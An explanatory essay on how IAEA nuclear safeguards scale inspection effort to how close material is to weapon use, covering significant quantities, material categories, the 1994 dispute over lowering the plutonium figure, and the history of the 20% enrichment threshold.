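# How nuclear inspectors match effort to the danger of the material, and whether AI verification could do the same

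## What nuclear inspectors check and why some material gets more attention

Nuclear safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that governments keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. Its inspectors visit reactors, fuel plants and stores, compare what they find with the official accounts, and report their conclusions once a year. They check ten kilograms of separated plutonium far more often than a hundred tonnes of natural uranium, because a government could turn the plutonium into bomb parts within weeks, while the uranium would take months and require an enrichment plant or a reactor.

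Over half a century, the IAEA has turned that intuition into numbers and working rules. Anyone verifying limits on artificial intelligence would face a similar problem, because there are too many computers and models to watch them all equally closely. The nuclear rules are an obvious place to look for a method.

### From ore to weapon material

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. It is about 0.7% uranium-235 and 99.3% uranium-238, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). A uranium bomb needs concentrated uranium-235 because neutrons of any speed can split it, while only fast neutrons can split uranium-238.

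Mills near the mine turn the ore into yellowcake, a crude uranium oxide. A conversion plant turns yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment. The enrichment plant separates this into two streams, one richer in uranium-235 and one poorer (depleted uranium). Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium (LEU), which typically contains a few per cent uranium-235, though some designs use natural uranium and skip enrichment. A fuel fabrication plant presses uranium dioxide into pellets, seals the pellets in metal rods and bundles the rods into fuel assemblies.

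Inside a reactor, a uranium-238 nucleus can capture a neutron, go through two radioactive decays and become plutonium-239, which neutrons of any speed can split. Every reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes some plutonium. The spent fuel still contains this plutonium, mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive fission products. A reprocessing plant can separate it chemically, and some countries then blend it with uranium and burn it again as mixed-oxide fuel. A reactor can similarly turn thorium, another natural metal, into uranium-233, which also works in a weapon.

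Weapon material can emerge at two main points on the route. One is an enrichment plant that enriches uranium to 20% uranium-235 or more, which the IAEA classes as highly enriched uranium (HEU). The other is a reprocessing plant. The IAEA calls plutonium, HEU and uranium-233 direct-use material because a bomb-maker could use them without further enrichment or irradiation. Natural uranium, depleted uranium, LEU and thorium are indirect-use material. Spent fuel counts as direct-use material because it contains plutonium, but extracting that plutonium requires handling highly radioactive fuel and separating the plutonium chemically, so the IAEA keeps a separate category for it.

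### What a state has to declare

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) renounces nuclear weapons and agrees to let the IAEA check that it complies. A committee of the IAEA's board worked out the terms in 1970 and 1971. They are set out in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153, after its document number. It is the template for what are now called comprehensive safeguards agreements. Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, trace some of its inconsistencies to compromises among the negotiators.

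"Comprehensive" means the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, wherever it controls them. The five nuclear powers choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection, and a few states outside the treaty accept checks only on particular plants or materials.

A state that signs must run a national system of accounts for nuclear material and send the IAEA an initial report of all the material it holds. It must then report any change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happens, and send a full balance within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. It must also provide design information for each plant, including the layout, where material is kept and moved, and how the operator counts it. If the state believes it may have lost more than an agreed amount, it must tell the IAEA without delay.

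The drafters treated materials unequally even here. The accounts exclude mines and ore mills and begin only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or to make into fuel. A state may also ask the IAEA to exempt small holdings from safeguards, up to one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium.

### What inspectors do

Inspectors treat diversion, meaning the removal of declared material for weapons or for unknown purposes, as possible in every country. A booklet by the IAEA (1985) compares this to airport security, where staff screen every bag without suspecting any particular passenger. Inspectors look for anomalies, such as a gap in the accounts or a damaged seal, because they are unlikely to catch someone in the act of removing plutonium. They then try to find the cause, which is usually an innocent recording or measurement error.

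Inspectors mainly do an audit. The IAEA divides each plant into material balance areas, zones drawn so that someone can measure everything that crosses the boundary. Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kg of material, receives 40 kg and ships out 35 kg. The books should show 105 kg. If the stocktaking finds 104.6 kg, the 0.4 kg difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF). Inspectors check the operator's records against the state's reports, and both against their own accounts.

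Inspectors also check the plant's records against the material itself. They count containers and fuel assemblies and read their identity numbers. They measure radiation to check the contents without opening anything, check the calibration of the plant's instruments, and send samples to a laboratory for chemical analysis.

Seals and cameras cover the weeks between inspections. They also save labour, because inspectors do not need to re-measure a container whose seal is intact. Under the model agreement, however, these containment and surveillance measures complement accountancy, which is the measure "of fundamental importance". A broken seal does not prove that material is missing, so inspectors measure what was behind it to find out.

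Most of this happens in routine inspections, where inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" in a plant and see its records. They use ad hoc inspections mainly to verify the state's initial report and international shipments. If the IAEA finds the state's information inadequate, it can consult the government and then seek a special inspection with wider access.

How well an audit works depends heavily on the kind of plant. In an item plant, all the material stays in units that inspectors can identify individually and that nobody opens on site. Most reactors are item plants, and so are storage sites for fuel assemblies. If the books list 157 assemblies and inspectors count 156, the missing one needs an explanation.

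A bulk plant handles its material loose, as powder, liquid, gas or large numbers of unmarked pellets. Some of it sticks to pipes and filters, and every scale and assay has some error, so the books and the stocktaking never quite agree. Even an honest operator will therefore report some material unaccounted for (MUF) every year, and a dishonest one can try to hide a theft inside it, which inspectors call "diversion into MUF". A theft is easier to hide this way in a bigger plant. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, note that governments and the IAEA had to draw up special guidelines for large reprocessing plants, because so much plutonium would pass through them that accountancy could not detect the loss of one bomb's worth in a year.

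Enrichment and reprocessing plants, the two places where weapon material can emerge, are both bulk plants, so simple counting does not work there.

A government could divert material in two ways. In an abrupt diversion, it takes a bomb's worth at once. In a protracted diversion, it repeatedly removes small amounts that add up to a bomb's worth over one accounting period, roughly a year. Protracted diversion is easier to hide at bulk plants, because each small loss can pass for measurement error. Carlson and his co-authors explain that evaluating the MUF after a stocktaking can expose protracted diversion, while abrupt diversion calls for inspections between stocktakings.

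### Two clauses that make effort unequal

The practice of giving some material more attention rests on two paragraphs of INFCIRC/153.

Paragraph 28 sets the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence through the risk of early discovery. Bytchkov and Carlson report that an earlier draft had the narrower aim of measuring MUF. The negotiators preferred "detection of diversion" because inspectors could also achieve it by other means, such as cameras and seals. The paragraph also includes the phrase "for purposes unknown", so the IAEA does not have to prove that missing plutonium went into a weapon.

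The paragraph gives no figure for "significant" and no deadline for "timely", so no inspector could plan a visit with it. The IAEA therefore restated the aim as detecting, in time, the diversion of one significant quantity (SQ) from a given plant. An SQ is roughly enough nuclear material that someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive from it.

Paragraph 6(c) calls for concentrating verification on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material "from which nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices could readily be made". For other nuclear material, the IAEA is to keep verification to a minimum, as long as this does not hamper safeguards as a whole. The drafters listed this unequal effort alongside random sampling as a way to get the best value for money. The same agreement also obliges the IAEA to avoid hampering a country's economic development.

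In its 1985 booklet, the IAEA said that inspectors at power reactors running on natural uranium or LEU focused on the spent fuel, because that is where the plutonium is. If the reactor ran on plutonium or HEU, they focused on the fresh fuel. At research reactors and bulk plants, they focused on any HEU and plutonium present.

### The Safeguards Criteria and the inspection goal

The IAEA wrote an internal rulebook, the Safeguards Criteria, between 1988 and 1995 so that inspectors would apply these clauses consistently in dozens of countries. It built on earlier standards for judging how well inspections had gone, and inspectors began using the new rules in 1991. For each type of plant, the Criteria specify which activities inspectors carry out, how often and how intensively, depending on the amount and type of material.

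The Criteria rest on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the IAEA cannot rule out any state's ability to convert diverted material into a form fit for a weapon, whatever is known about that state. The same assumption applies to a country with one research reactor and no visible means of reprocessing as to a country with a full fuel cycle. This suits an international body because it does not have to tell one member that it looks more dangerous than another. It also means that the IAEA has to base its grading on the material and the plant, since the assumption ignores differences between countries.

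This approach wastes some effort. If a country has no hidden reprocessing plant, frequent checks on its spent fuel guard against a route it cannot take. The IAEA has since moved towards planning for each country as a whole, though according to its glossary, the Criteria are still the main basis for inspection where no such plan exists.

The Criteria set a two-part inspection goal for each plant. For the quantity part, inspectors must do enough to conclude that, over the whole accounting period, nobody diverted one SQ or more and the plant did not secretly produce or separate direct-use material, for instance by irradiating undeclared uranium in a reactor. For the timeliness part, inspectors must check periodically during the year, often enough to conclude that no abrupt diversion of an SQ took place.

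Inspectors need both the thorough annual stocktaking and the quick monthly checks. The stocktaking would reveal the sudden removal of a bomb's worth of plutonium, but perhaps many months after it had been made into a weapon. The monthly checks would catch that removal sooner, but could easily miss a few grams a day disappearing from a powder line.

To turn the two-part goal into a schedule, the IAEA has to decide how much missing material inspectors should be able to detect, how soon, and with what probability. It also has to decide how many inspection days to use, within the ceilings that the safeguards agreement sets. Inspectors cannot measure everything, and a higher probability of detection requires more measurements. In the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the Director General confirmed that the Criteria require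 higher detection probabilities for direct-use material. Physics informs all four decisions but does not determine them. In 1985 the IAEA described its figures for quantity, time and probability as the product of "technico-political judgement and consensus".

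## Fixing the quantity that must not go missing

Each kind of nuclear material has its own significant quantity (SQ). These are the current values, from the IAEA's 2022 glossary:

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% (low-enriched, natural or depleted) | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
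| Thorium | 20 tonnes of thorium |

The IAEA counts plutonium by total weight, whatever its mix of isotopes. The only exception is plutonium that is at least 80% plutonium-238, which engineers use as a heat source in small electrical generators. For enriched uranium, only the uranium-235 counts, so the weight of one SQ depends on the enrichment:

total uranium in one SQ = uranium-235 in one SQ ÷ fraction of the uranium that is uranium-235

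One significant quantity (SQ) of natural or low-enriched uranium is the amount that contains 75 kg of uranium-235. For fresh reactor fuel enriched to 4%, that is 75 ÷ 0.04, or 1,875 kg of uranium. For natural uranium it is 75 ÷ 0.0071, or about 10,500 kg, which the IAEA rounds to ten tonnes. One SQ of plutonium is 8 kg, so a kilogram of plutonium counts for as much as 234 kg of the reactor fuel.

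The IAEA switches from the 75 kg value to the 25 kg value at 20% enrichment, so one SQ drops from about 375 kg of uranium just below that threshold to 125 kg at it.

An SQ measures the amount of material, not how soon it could be in a weapon. Ten kilograms of separated plutonium is 1.25 SQs, while a hundred tonnes of natural uranium is ten. Inspectors still check the plutonium far more often, because the IAEA accounts for how quickly material could be turned into a weapon separately, in its deadlines for detection.

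### What the figure includes and what it does not mean

The IAEA defines a significant quantity (SQ) as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This includes the material a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose during conversion and manufacturing, so an SQ is larger than the amount in the finished weapon.

This allowance makes the standard more lenient rather than adding a safety margin, because a larger SQ means more material can disappear before inspectors are expected to notice.

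The IAEA also warns against confusing an SQ with a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Critical mass is a physical property that depends on the material and its arrangement, while an SQ is a figure that a committee chose for planning inspections.

A weapon could be made from less than one SQ. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, was therefore wrong to call an SQ "the minimum amount" needed for an atomic bomb in a 2020 interview, which appears in Israel Hayom's *IAEA chief says Iran does not have enough uranium* (2020). On another occasion, the news site GDN Online quoted him as saying, "Having a significant quantity does not mean having a bomb". The two remarks are compatible, since a government with enough material still has to build the weapon.

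Newspapers make a smaller mistake with the uranium figure. The National's *Iran nears nuclear bomb yardstick as enriched uranium stock grows* (2022) gives the yardstick as 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. The IAEA's value is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount contained in about 28 kg of uranium at that enrichment. A diplomat told the paper that the amount needed in practice would depend on what further processing the metal needed.

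States may not divert even amounts smaller than one SQ. A state with a comprehensive agreement has promised to keep all its declared material out of weapons, so diverting one kilogram of plutonium breaks that promise even though an SQ is eight kilograms. The IAEA's definition of an abrupt diversion includes removals of less than one SQ if they make up a large part of the declared stock.

In practice, inspectors also follow up smaller losses, especially where they can count items. *Commonly Overlooked Material Attractiveness Issues* (Bathke, 2021), a set of slides from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, puts the plutonium in one spent fuel assembly from a pressurised-water reactor, a common type of power reactor, at between under 1 kg and 5 kg. A missing assembly therefore contains less than one SQ of plutonium, but no inspector would ignore it.

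### Where the values came from

The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts that advises the IAEA, had the job of putting a figure on "significant quantities". According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the panel worked on the problem for several years and decided that the IAEA needed four figures: a quantity, a detection time, a probability of detection and a probability of a false alarm.

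SAGSI submitted its estimates in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and explicitly not as requirements. The IAEA accepted them on those terms and later put them in its glossary, and they are still in use nearly half a century later.

Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, trace the values for direct-use material further back, to the IAEA's "threshold amounts", for which the agency cited a 1967 United Nations document. The IAEA defined a threshold amount as the approximate quantity "required for a single nuclear device". This is a much plainer claim about weapons than the cautious wording of the SQ, although the amounts are the same.

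The IAEA noted at the time that experienced weapon states could use significantly less material with highly sophisticated techniques, but it set this aside as a special case. Thomas Shea, writing for the IAEA in 1992, explained that the values related to a non-nuclear-weapon state acquiring its "first nuclear explosive". The IAEA therefore assumed an adversary without the experience of the established nuclear powers.

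### The demand for an eightfold cut

Cochran and Paine worked at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that also studied nuclear weapons. In August 1994 they wrote to Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, asking for an eightfold cut in the values for direct-use material. The value would drop from 8 kg to 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233, and from 25 kg to 3 kg for uranium-235 in HEU. In the accompanying report, which they revised in 1995, they called the existing values "technically indefensible".

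Cochran and Paine mainly argued that assuming an inexperienced bomb-maker no longer justified the figures, if it ever had. They held that even a state with modest technology could build its first weapon with less than one SQ, including the material lost along the way. Safeguards also apply to technically advanced countries such as Japan and Germany. They concluded that the IAEA should assume every country has access to advanced technology, since much of the necessary knowledge was already public.

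They also thought it imprudent to raise the threshold to allow for manufacturing losses. Much of the material that a manufacturer counts as lost is scrap, and a determined government could recover a significant part of it.

Cochran and Paine also argued that a government could take material from several plants at once. If it removed 5 kg of plutonium from each of three plants, every loss would be below one SQ, but it would have 15 kg. They therefore wanted the SQ to be considerably smaller than the amount needed for one weapon, whatever that amount was. This seems right for any system that sets its goal plant by plant.

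The IAEA's spokesman, David Kyd, conceded to the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said, and those states set the benchmarks. He added that the countries able to make a bomb with less material were those with sophisticated weapons knowledge.

Other specialists disagreed about how far the figure should fall. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government on nuclear weapons, told the *New York Times* that the plutonium value should drop to 4 kg at most, and perhaps somewhat lower. Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at Los Alamos for two decades, said that announcing any lower standard would be a "self-deluding mistake". He accepted that skilled designers could use less material but doubted that terrorists could. This is a weak defence of the IAEA's figure, because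 IAEA inspections are meant to catch governments, which can employ skilled designers. Cochran and Paine reprint both newspaper articles in their report.

### Why American agencies use smaller numbers

The US Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, uses 4 kg of plutonium as its equivalent of the SQ. Bathke attributes the difference from the IAEA's 8 kg to the two organizations' different assumptions about their adversaries, though he describes neither adversary. The 4 kg figure shows that a government with detailed knowledge of weapons thinks half an SQ is worth planning for, but because the assumptions differ, it does not by itself prove the IAEA wrong.

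American rules on guarding and accounting for material start lower still. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear companies, applied its strictest rules at what it called a formula quantity. A company reached this level when the following sum came to 5,000 grams or more:

grams of uranium-235 in HEU + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Two kilograms of plutonium alone would reach the threshold, and so would 1 kg of plutonium stored with 2.5 kg of uranium-235. The table lists these amounts, as Cochran and Paine reported them in 1995, alongside the other figures in the dispute.

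| Figure | Purpose | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in HEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA significant quantity | Planning inspections to detect diversion by a state | 8 kg | 25 kg |
| US Energy Department equivalent | Planning against a different adversary | 4 kg | – |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission formula quantity | Strictest security and accounting for licensed companies | 2 kg | 5 kg |
| US Energy Department Category I, metal and directly convertible material | The department's strictest security and accounting | 2 kg | 5 kg |
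| US Energy Department Category I, other high-grade chemical forms | The department's strictest security and accounting | 6 kg | 20 kg |
| Cochran and Paine's proposal | Replacing the IAEA's values | 1 kg | 3 kg |

The American thresholds determine which stores need the tightest protection, and a country can set such a threshold low if it has few stores and owns or licenses all of them. But the IAEA has to show that nothing has gone missing from other people's plants, using instruments that may not detect a loss of 1 kg.

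The Energy Department also adjusted its thresholds for chemical form, and tripled the plutonium figure when the material was not ready to use. The IAEA uses 8 kg for both plutonium metal and plutonium still in spent fuel, and accounts for the difference in its estimates of conversion time.

### What a smaller quantity would do to the workload

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, estimates that cutting the significant quantity for plutonium from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. The IAEA tries to visit often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between inspections, and someone removing plutonium at a steady rate would collect 4 kg in half the time needed for 8 kg.

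But the doubling is only a rule of thumb. Someone who takes all the material at once does not need time to collect it, so the interval between visits then depends on how quickly they could turn it into weapon parts. Cochran notes that substantially lower SQ values could also significantly affect estimates of that time.

The extra work would also come from stores that are now too small to matter much. A laboratory with 3 kg of plutonium holds less than half an SQ today. Under the eightfold cut it would hold three SQs, and the IAEA would have to worry about someone taking all of it at once. Cochran and Paine accepted that inspectors would have to visit small stocks of direct-use material more often, in case a government combined several of them.

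The hardest problem is at bulk plants, where measurement error can hide a loss. Cochran and Paine give a simplified example of a plant that makes about 700 kg of plutonium a year into mixed-oxide fuel. Each year, about 15 kg less plutonium comes out than went in. The operator says the missing plutonium is stuck inside the sealed equipment, but can measure it there only to within about 10%. After one year the uncertainty is 1.5 kg, and it grows by another 1.5 kg each year until someone cleans out the equipment.

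With an SQ of 8 kg, the uncertainty takes a little over five years to reach one SQ. At 4 kg it takes two years and eight months, and at 1 kg eight months. By then the IAEA can no longer rule out that an SQ is missing, so it would have to ask the operator to stop production, clean out the equipment and weigh what is there. With an SQ of 1 kg, a plant that now has to do this every five years would have to do it more than once a year. In real plants the uncertainty would grow faster, because the operator also makes errors in measuring the plutonium that enters and leaves.

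The example also shows a problem with the existing value. A government could turn plutonium oxide into weapon parts within a few weeks, so an alarm that takes five years to go off is of little use. Cutting the SQ to 1 kg would shorten that to eight months, which is still far too late. The plant needs better measurements or more frequent clean-outs, and a smaller SQ would help mainly by forcing the operator to provide them.

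The nuclear industry understood this and objected. Marilyn Meigs, of the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, told the *New York Times* that the proposal had a "hidden agenda" of shutting down reprocessing. She said companies would have to refit all their facilities to measure smaller quantities, at a cost nobody would pay. Cochran replied that if the world needed weapon-usable material in commerce, it should at least have safeguards that could protect it.

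Kyd estimated that the IAEA's annual spending on inspections, then $68 million, could easily double. The agency had about 200 inspectors for some 1,000 nuclear facilities in 60 countries. Neither his estimate nor Moore's is a worked-out budget, and the two are hard to reconcile. Moore expects halving the plutonium value to double the number of inspections, while Kyd was responding to a proposal to cut it by a factor of eight. Both still imply a large cost for an agency that Moore considers chronically underfunded, which is why he describes any change to the values as a politically charged issue among the member states.

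### Does the objection defeat the number?

Moore defends the SQ by arguing that people misunderstand its purpose, which is to set the detection goals that determine what kind of inspections a plant needs and how often. He rejects the common descriptions of the SQ as the approximate or minimum amount needed for a weapon.

This answers only part of the objection. The IAEA's definition still refers to the possibility of making a nuclear explosive, and the older "threshold amount" was openly an estimate of what one device required. Anyone who reads that an explosive cannot be ruled out at 8 kg will naturally assume that it can be ruled out at 5 kg. Cochran and Paine were right about that, and the IAEA's spokesman came close to saying so. Their eightfold cut is more disputable, because Garwin agreed that the quantity should be lower but would have started by halving it.

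The misunderstanding has practical consequences. Cochran and Paine cite the Central Intelligence Agency's estimate that North Korea had separated 8 to 9 kg of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs by the usual rule of thumb. They estimate that it could have been enough for five or more. A government deciding how to respond to North Korea would want to know which estimate was closer, and it cannot learn that from a figure meant for planning inspections.

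The SQ is easier to defend as a planning unit, because the proportions between the values matter more than their absolute size for dividing a fixed amount of effort. If the IAEA divided every value by eight but received no more money, its inspectors would visit the same plants and take the same measurements, because the relative importance of the materials would not have changed. Only the reported results would change, since the same work gives a lower chance of detecting a smaller loss.

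Bruno Pellaud, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department, replied to Cochran and Paine in September 1994 that the amount of checking depends on the SQ, the probability of detection and the timeliness goal together. He added that there is some chance of detecting the diversion of any amount. A plan designed around 8 kg can still detect the diversion of 7.9 kg. The IAEA had repeatedly reviewed its values, considering the mass and isotopes of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and each time had found too little reason to change them.

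Cost is a good reason to choose one planning figure over another, but it does not affect how much plutonium a weapon needs. By including cost, Pellaud confirmed that the significant quantity (SQ) is partly a budget decision. This would do little harm if the IAEA said so whenever it used the figure. But when governments and newspapers hear that no significant quantity is missing, they take it to mean that nobody has diverted enough for a bomb.

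Moore reaches a similar position from the other side. If a state could divert enough for a weapon without exceeding the current SQ, he writes, there is arguably a "hole" in the system. He wants governments to recognise the gap, keep evaluating it and change the values if the risk becomes too great, though he does not call for an immediate cut to the SQ. Publishing the chance of detecting 4 kg and 1 kg alongside the figure for 8 kg would be a cheap way to start and would require no extra inspections.

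### Uneven values for different materials

If planning depends on the proportions between the values, those proportions need to be sensible, and some are doubtful. Cochran gives the example of 375 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, which counts as one SQ at the low-enriched rate. Further enrichment would keep nearly all of its uranium-235 and yield about three SQs of HEU, so counting the material as one SQ understates what a government could make from it.

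Ten tonnes of natural uranium, also one SQ, contain about 71 kg of uranium-235. An enrichment plant typically leaves some of this in its waste. If the waste is 0.2% to 0.3% uranium-235, the range Cochran uses, the plant would recover roughly 41 to 51 kg, or 1.6 to 2 SQs of HEU.

Depleted uranium is often the waste from enrichment, so putting it through an enrichment plant again would recover little or nothing. A government could still irradiate it in a reactor to make plutonium, so the IAEA has a reason to keep track of it. But if inspectors gave the same attention to every significant quantity (SQ) of uranium enriched below 20%, they would put too much effort into depleted uranium and too little into uranium just under 20%, which includes some of the fuel developers want for new reactors.

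Cochran and Paine's proposal would have made this mismatch worse, because it lowered the values only for direct-use material and kept the 75 kg value for low-enriched uranium. With an SQ of 3 kg for HEU, the same 375 kg of uranium would still count as one SQ before further enrichment, but as about 25 afterwards.

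## Sorting material by how close it is to a weapon

The uranium values jump at 20% enrichment because the IAEA sorts nuclear material into categories before it counts anything. It then applies a quantity and a deadline to each category.

The first split is between direct-use and indirect-use material. The IAEA then divides direct-use material according to whether it still contains substantial amounts of fission products from a reactor, which makes three categories:

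| Category | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use material | Separated plutonium, fresh highly enriched uranium (HEU), uranium-233, fresh mixed-oxide fuel |
| Irradiated direct-use material | Plutonium in spent fuel, HEU in used research reactor fuel |
| Indirect-use material | Low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium, thorium |

Chemical form does not affect the split between direct and indirect use. Fresh mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, counts as direct-use material because a chemical plant could separate the plutonium. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) counts as indirect-use material however pure it is, because purifying it does not raise its share of uranium-235. Raising that share takes an enrichment plant, which is much harder to build than a chemical plant.

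Neptunium and americium, two other elements that form in reactor fuel, might also work in a weapon but fall outside the legal definitions of nuclear material. The IAEA tracks separated stocks of both through a special monitoring scheme, so it did not have to revise the definitions.

### Why spent fuel ranks below separated plutonium

Spent fuel counts as direct-use material because a government that diverted it would need neither an enrichment plant nor a reactor to obtain plutonium.

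The plutonium in spent fuel would still have to be separated in a shielded plant, and the IAEA estimates that converting it for use in a weapon would take months in total, rather than days or weeks. Inspectors therefore have longer to notice that spent fuel is missing, though the significant quantity (SQ) is the same as for separated plutonium.

### All plutonium counts alike

Power reactor fuel usually stays in the reactor for years, and its plutonium gradually accumulates isotopes that weapon designers would rather avoid. Governments making plutonium for weapons take the fuel out much sooner. People in the field call the first kind of plutonium reactor-grade and the second weapon-grade, and some have argued that reactor-grade material deserves less attention.

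The IAEA makes no such distinction. Its only exception is the one for the plutonium-238 used as a heat source.

The US Energy Department supported the stricter view in 1997. It concluded that a state or a smaller group could build a weapon from reactor-grade plutonium using designs no more sophisticated than first-generation ones (quoted in Kemp, Lyman and colleagues' 2024 *Science* article on reactor fuel). Reactor-grade plutonium is therefore not safe to ignore, even if a bomb-maker might prefer weapon-grade.

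A single class also keeps operators from gaming the rules. If reactor-grade plutonium had looser rules, an operator could influence how closely inspectors watched its plutonium by choosing when to unload the fuel.

### Uranium below 20% counts by its uranium-235

The 75 kg value for uranium below 20% enrichment reflects how much uranium-235 is present, but not how much enrichment work has already been done.

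Most of that work comes early, because an enrichment plant removes most of the uranium-238 at the start. About 141 kg of natural uranium contains 1 kg of uranium-235. At 4.95% enrichment, the same kilogram is in about 20 kg of uranium, and at 19.75%, in about 5 kg. Ignoring the uranium-235 lost in waste, the plant removes about 121 kg of uranium-238 to reach 4.95% and only about 15 kg more to reach 19.75%.

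The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, gives a similar picture in *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU)*. Producers of HALEU, the upper part of the LEU range, usually start from uranium enriched to 4.95%, which has already had about 85% of the enrichment work needed to make HALEU. HALEU is in turn a better starting point for weapon-grade uranium than ordinary fuel is, because a government could finish enriching it sooner and in a smaller plant that would be harder to find.

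### Finer scales for guards and analysts

The IAEA itself publishes a finer scale, but for a different purpose. Its recommendations on physical protection, known as INFCIRC/225, advise governments how heavily to guard nuclear material against theft. The categories depend on both type and amount, as the World Nuclear Association sets out:

| Unirradiated material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
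|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Between 500 g and 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium at 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Between 1 kg and 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium from 10% to just under 20% | Never | 10 kg or more | Between 1 kg and 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10% | Never | Never | 10 kg or more |

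Category I measures aim to prevent theft, while Category II measures aim to detect it early. Guards therefore protect HALEU more heavily than ordinary fuel, whereas the IAEA's safeguards categories don't distinguish between the two. But the required protection still jumps sharply at 20% enrichment. A store with 30 kg of uranium at exactly 20% holds 6 kg of uranium-235 and belongs in Category I, while a store with 30 tonnes at 19.75% holds almost six tonnes and belongs in Category II.

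Radioactivity also affects how closely material needs to be guarded, because it endangers a thief. Fuel that was in Category I or II before it entered a reactor may drop one category while its unshielded radiation exceeds one gray per hour at one metre, enough to give a person a fatal dose within several hours. Once the radiation falls below that level, a government should guard the fuel as if it had never been in a reactor.

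The US Energy Department also considers chemical and physical form, sorting material into five attractiveness levels. Level A is assembled weapons, pure metal and high-grade compounds come next, and level E is highly irradiated material and other material poorly suited to weapons. This scale is why the department sets higher Category I thresholds for less convenient chemical forms. Even on this scale, all uranium enriched below 20% goes into the bottom level.

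Charles Bathke and other researchers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory devised a score called a figure of merit. They calculate it from physical properties, including the heat and radiation the material gives off, and a higher score means the material is more useful to a weapon-maker. Analysts can use it to compare the fuels of two proposed reactors, for example. The score is continuous, so it does not jump when uranium reaches 20% enrichment.

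A graded scale also allows for judgments that fall between "direct" and "indirect". According to Lyman's *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025), US laboratory reports describe the direct use of HALEU in weapons as impractical but not impossible.

The IAEA has less use for such fine distinctions because its inspectors are looking for diversion by governments. Terrorist groups cannot build enrichment plants, as the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) points out, so the main worry about theft is that a group might obtain HEU that someone else has made. Natural uranium would be almost useless to such a group, and INFCIRC/225 recommends only prudent management of it. Inspectors still have to account for it by the tonne, because a government can build an enrichment plant. Chemical form also matters less to inspectors, because converting an oxide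 into metal might defeat thieves but would delay a government by only a few weeks.

Having only a few classes also suits an agency that has to apply the same rules to every member, because each extra boundary between classes gives inspectors another measurement to make and governments another number to dispute.

### Where the 20% line came from

The United States began exporting research reactors in the 1950s, under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Higher enrichment made the reactors more compact and more useful for research, so the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to allow as high a level of enrichment as it safely could. It sought advice from Los Alamos in 1954, and concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10% could not be used in a weapon in any quantity, but that uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% could be if a country had enough of it.

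The US government set two limits. Exported fuel could not be enriched above 20%, and no country could hold more than a certain total of fuel enriched to between 10% and 20%. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, recounts in *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* that the government later abandoned the cap on quantity. It kept the enrichment limit, which had been safe only in combination with the cap.

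For a while even that limit had little effect. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used research reactors to win allies and supplied about forty countries with fuel enriched to more than 90%. The US government revived the 20% limit for new reactor exports after India's first nuclear test in 1974.

The question came up again when the IAEA was settling its planning values. A State Department cable of October 1977 shows that the US government preferred to start the high-enriched class at 10% but would accept 20%. It opposed a separate class for uranium between the two figures.

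Officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US civilian regulator, were unimpressed by the figures in the cable. Shea and Smith (1978), in *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles*, told the commissioners that the figures were not based on a formal study. The NRC's staff wanted 20%, mainly because US domestic rules already used it and the State Department had given no reason to change. They also wrote that no quantity of low-enriched uranium could be used directly in an explosive. That agreed with the 1954 advice for uranium below 10%, but not between 10% and 20%.

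The IAEA adopted the 20% threshold, and its first glossary in 1980 classed everything below it as indirect-use material. The State Department's cable does not show what analysis the IAEA or other governments had done. But the American argument was largely about consistency with an existing rule, which originated in a compromise over research reactors.

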